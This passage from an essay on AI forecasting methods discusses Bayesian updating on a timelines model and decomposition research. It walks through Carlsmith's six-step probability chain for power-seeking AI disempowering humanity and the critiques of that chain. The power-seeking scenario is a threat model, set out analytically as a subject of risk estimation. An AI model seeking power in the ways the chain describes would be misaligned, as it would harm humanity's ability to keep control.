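But three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The runs that survive the filter are therefore unusual, and a surprise this large is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the model in August and thought a speed-up like this had a 40% chance if the model was wrong. After seeing the speed-up, she should be only (0.9 × 0.04)/(0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4), or 47%, confident in the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusion. The close agreement of the three methods in August was weaker support than it seemed, because they share most of the model's other assumptions.

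### Chains of necessary steps

Another way to break up a forecast is to list steps that must all happen and multiply their probabilities. The best-known AI example is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which has six premises about the period to 2070.

| Step, assuming all those before it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 65% |
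| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Building it so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a version that does but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
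| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities shows a reader what her overall view commits her to. If she thinks this catastrophe has an even chance, her six probabilities must average about 89%. The product is also sensitive to its inputs. It would be 12% if the first five probabilities were each ten points higher, and under 2% if each were ten points lower.

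Critics object that multiplying probabilities along a long chain of stages tends to give answers that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his colleague Nate Soares raised it against Carlsmith's report. Critics often cite an August 2015 article in which Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, and he won the nomination. One outcome can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the reasoning was flawed because a candidate who has survived four stages is much stronger than people imagined in 2015, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%.

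This is easy to get wrong in Carlsmith's chain too. The fifth step is conditional on AI systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. A reader who estimates it by thinking about today's AI and institutions will give the wrong number, though it isn't obvious in which direction, because such a disaster would also put people on their guard.

People's reluctance to give high probabilities adds to the problem. Six steps that each have a 90% chance have a 53% chance of all happening. With λ at 0.7, someone who believes 90% writes 78%, and six of those multiply to 23%. The more steps an author divides a likely event into, the less likely it will look. This bias has little effect on Carlsmith's 5%, however. Most of his figures are close to 50%, where the bias is weak, and reversing it (with the last step counted as certain) gives about 6%. His critics have to show that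 particular steps should have much higher probabilities, especially the 40% for how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power.

A chain also leaves out the probability of routes that skip a step. Suppose careless developers had a 3% chance of causing the same catastrophe even if such AI turned out not to be much harder to make safe. That would add 0.52 × 0.60 × 0.03, or almost one percentage point. Other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to seize power for themselves, lie outside the question Carlsmith asked, so his figure isn't an estimate of the total risk from AI. He raised his estimate to over 10% in 2022.

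### Does splitting a question make the answer better?

Psychologists have tested decomposition mostly on quantities that somebody could look up. In 1975 J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues found that people estimated unfamiliar figures better when they first estimated the parts. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Armstrong tested 280 people on ten problems and found that decomposition helped when the quantity was extremely large and people were very unsure of it. For other quantities it often made estimates worse. In 1993 Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Thomas Mullin asked people for full probability distributions and found that decomposition improved neither accuracy nor calibration.

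Whether estimating the parts is better than guessing directly depends on how the errors combine. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10, and a forecaster instead multiplies four quantities, each of which she can estimate to within a factor of 2. If her errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√4 = 4. If all four errors go the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 2⁴ = 16, which is worse than the direct guess.

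The shared misses in the 2022 tournament suggest that forecasts about AI are closer to the second case. If a forecaster is wrong about the pace of AI progress, decomposition gives her several wrong numbers instead of one, though she learns of the mistake sooner because the numbers can be checked at different times. None of the experiments compared variable-based forecasts of a new technology with a list of scenarios, so it is not known whether the method is more accurate there. The main reasons to use it are its coverage and the ability to check its answers.

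### What the method costs, and what the menu is good for

The most obvious drawback of forecasting the variables is the time it takes. A LEAP survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The institute pays experts about $167 a survey, and 23% fewer of them completed the second survey than the first. Forecasting four variables at three dates, with three quantiles each, requires 36 numbers, not counting any for how the variables are linked.

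The links between variables are harder to forecast than the variables themselves. Fully describing three yes-or-no variables takes seven probabilities, one for each variable, one for each pair and one for all three together. Nine variables have 36 pairs. Few experts have an opinion about all of them, and a forecaster who leaves them out is assuming that the variables are independent, which is itself a strong claim. It is more realistic to estimate only a few links that could change a decision.

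AI may make it cheaper to answer the questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, for which a team of superforecasters would take weeks and charge thousands of dollars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which a group of AI models tracks the chances of several catastrophes almost in real time. But Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges, and an author needs those to state how variables depend on each other.

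Some variables are also hard to forecast. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. The technical forecasts mostly came true, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. Forecasters can base a distribution for the length of software tasks on a trend, but they have little on which to base a probability for coordinated regulation. Presenting the two side by side can make them look equally reliable.

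Defenders of short scenario lists can add that a minister with ten minutes can't use 36 numbers and a table of correlations. She can remember three scenarios, and a concrete story may show her a consequence that a distribution of work hours would not. Stories can also contain quantities that can be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their story with events in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on its quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which later data raised to roughly 75%.

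This is a good argument for ending with a menu, but not for starting with one. From the linked column of the table of eight futures, the author could publish four lines:

- rapid progress with wide adoption, 16%
- rapid progress with narrow adoption, 4%
- slower progress with wide adoption, 34%
- slower progress with narrow adoption, 46%

The four probabilities total 100% without scaling, and every possible 2030 fits exactly one line, provided she publishes her thresholds for "rapid" and "wide". She can cover regulation in one more sentence, giving it a 50% chance if progress is rapid and 25% if it isn't. She can add a story to each line for readers who want one. For a reader who cares more about regulation than adoption, she can work out four different lines from the same forecasts.
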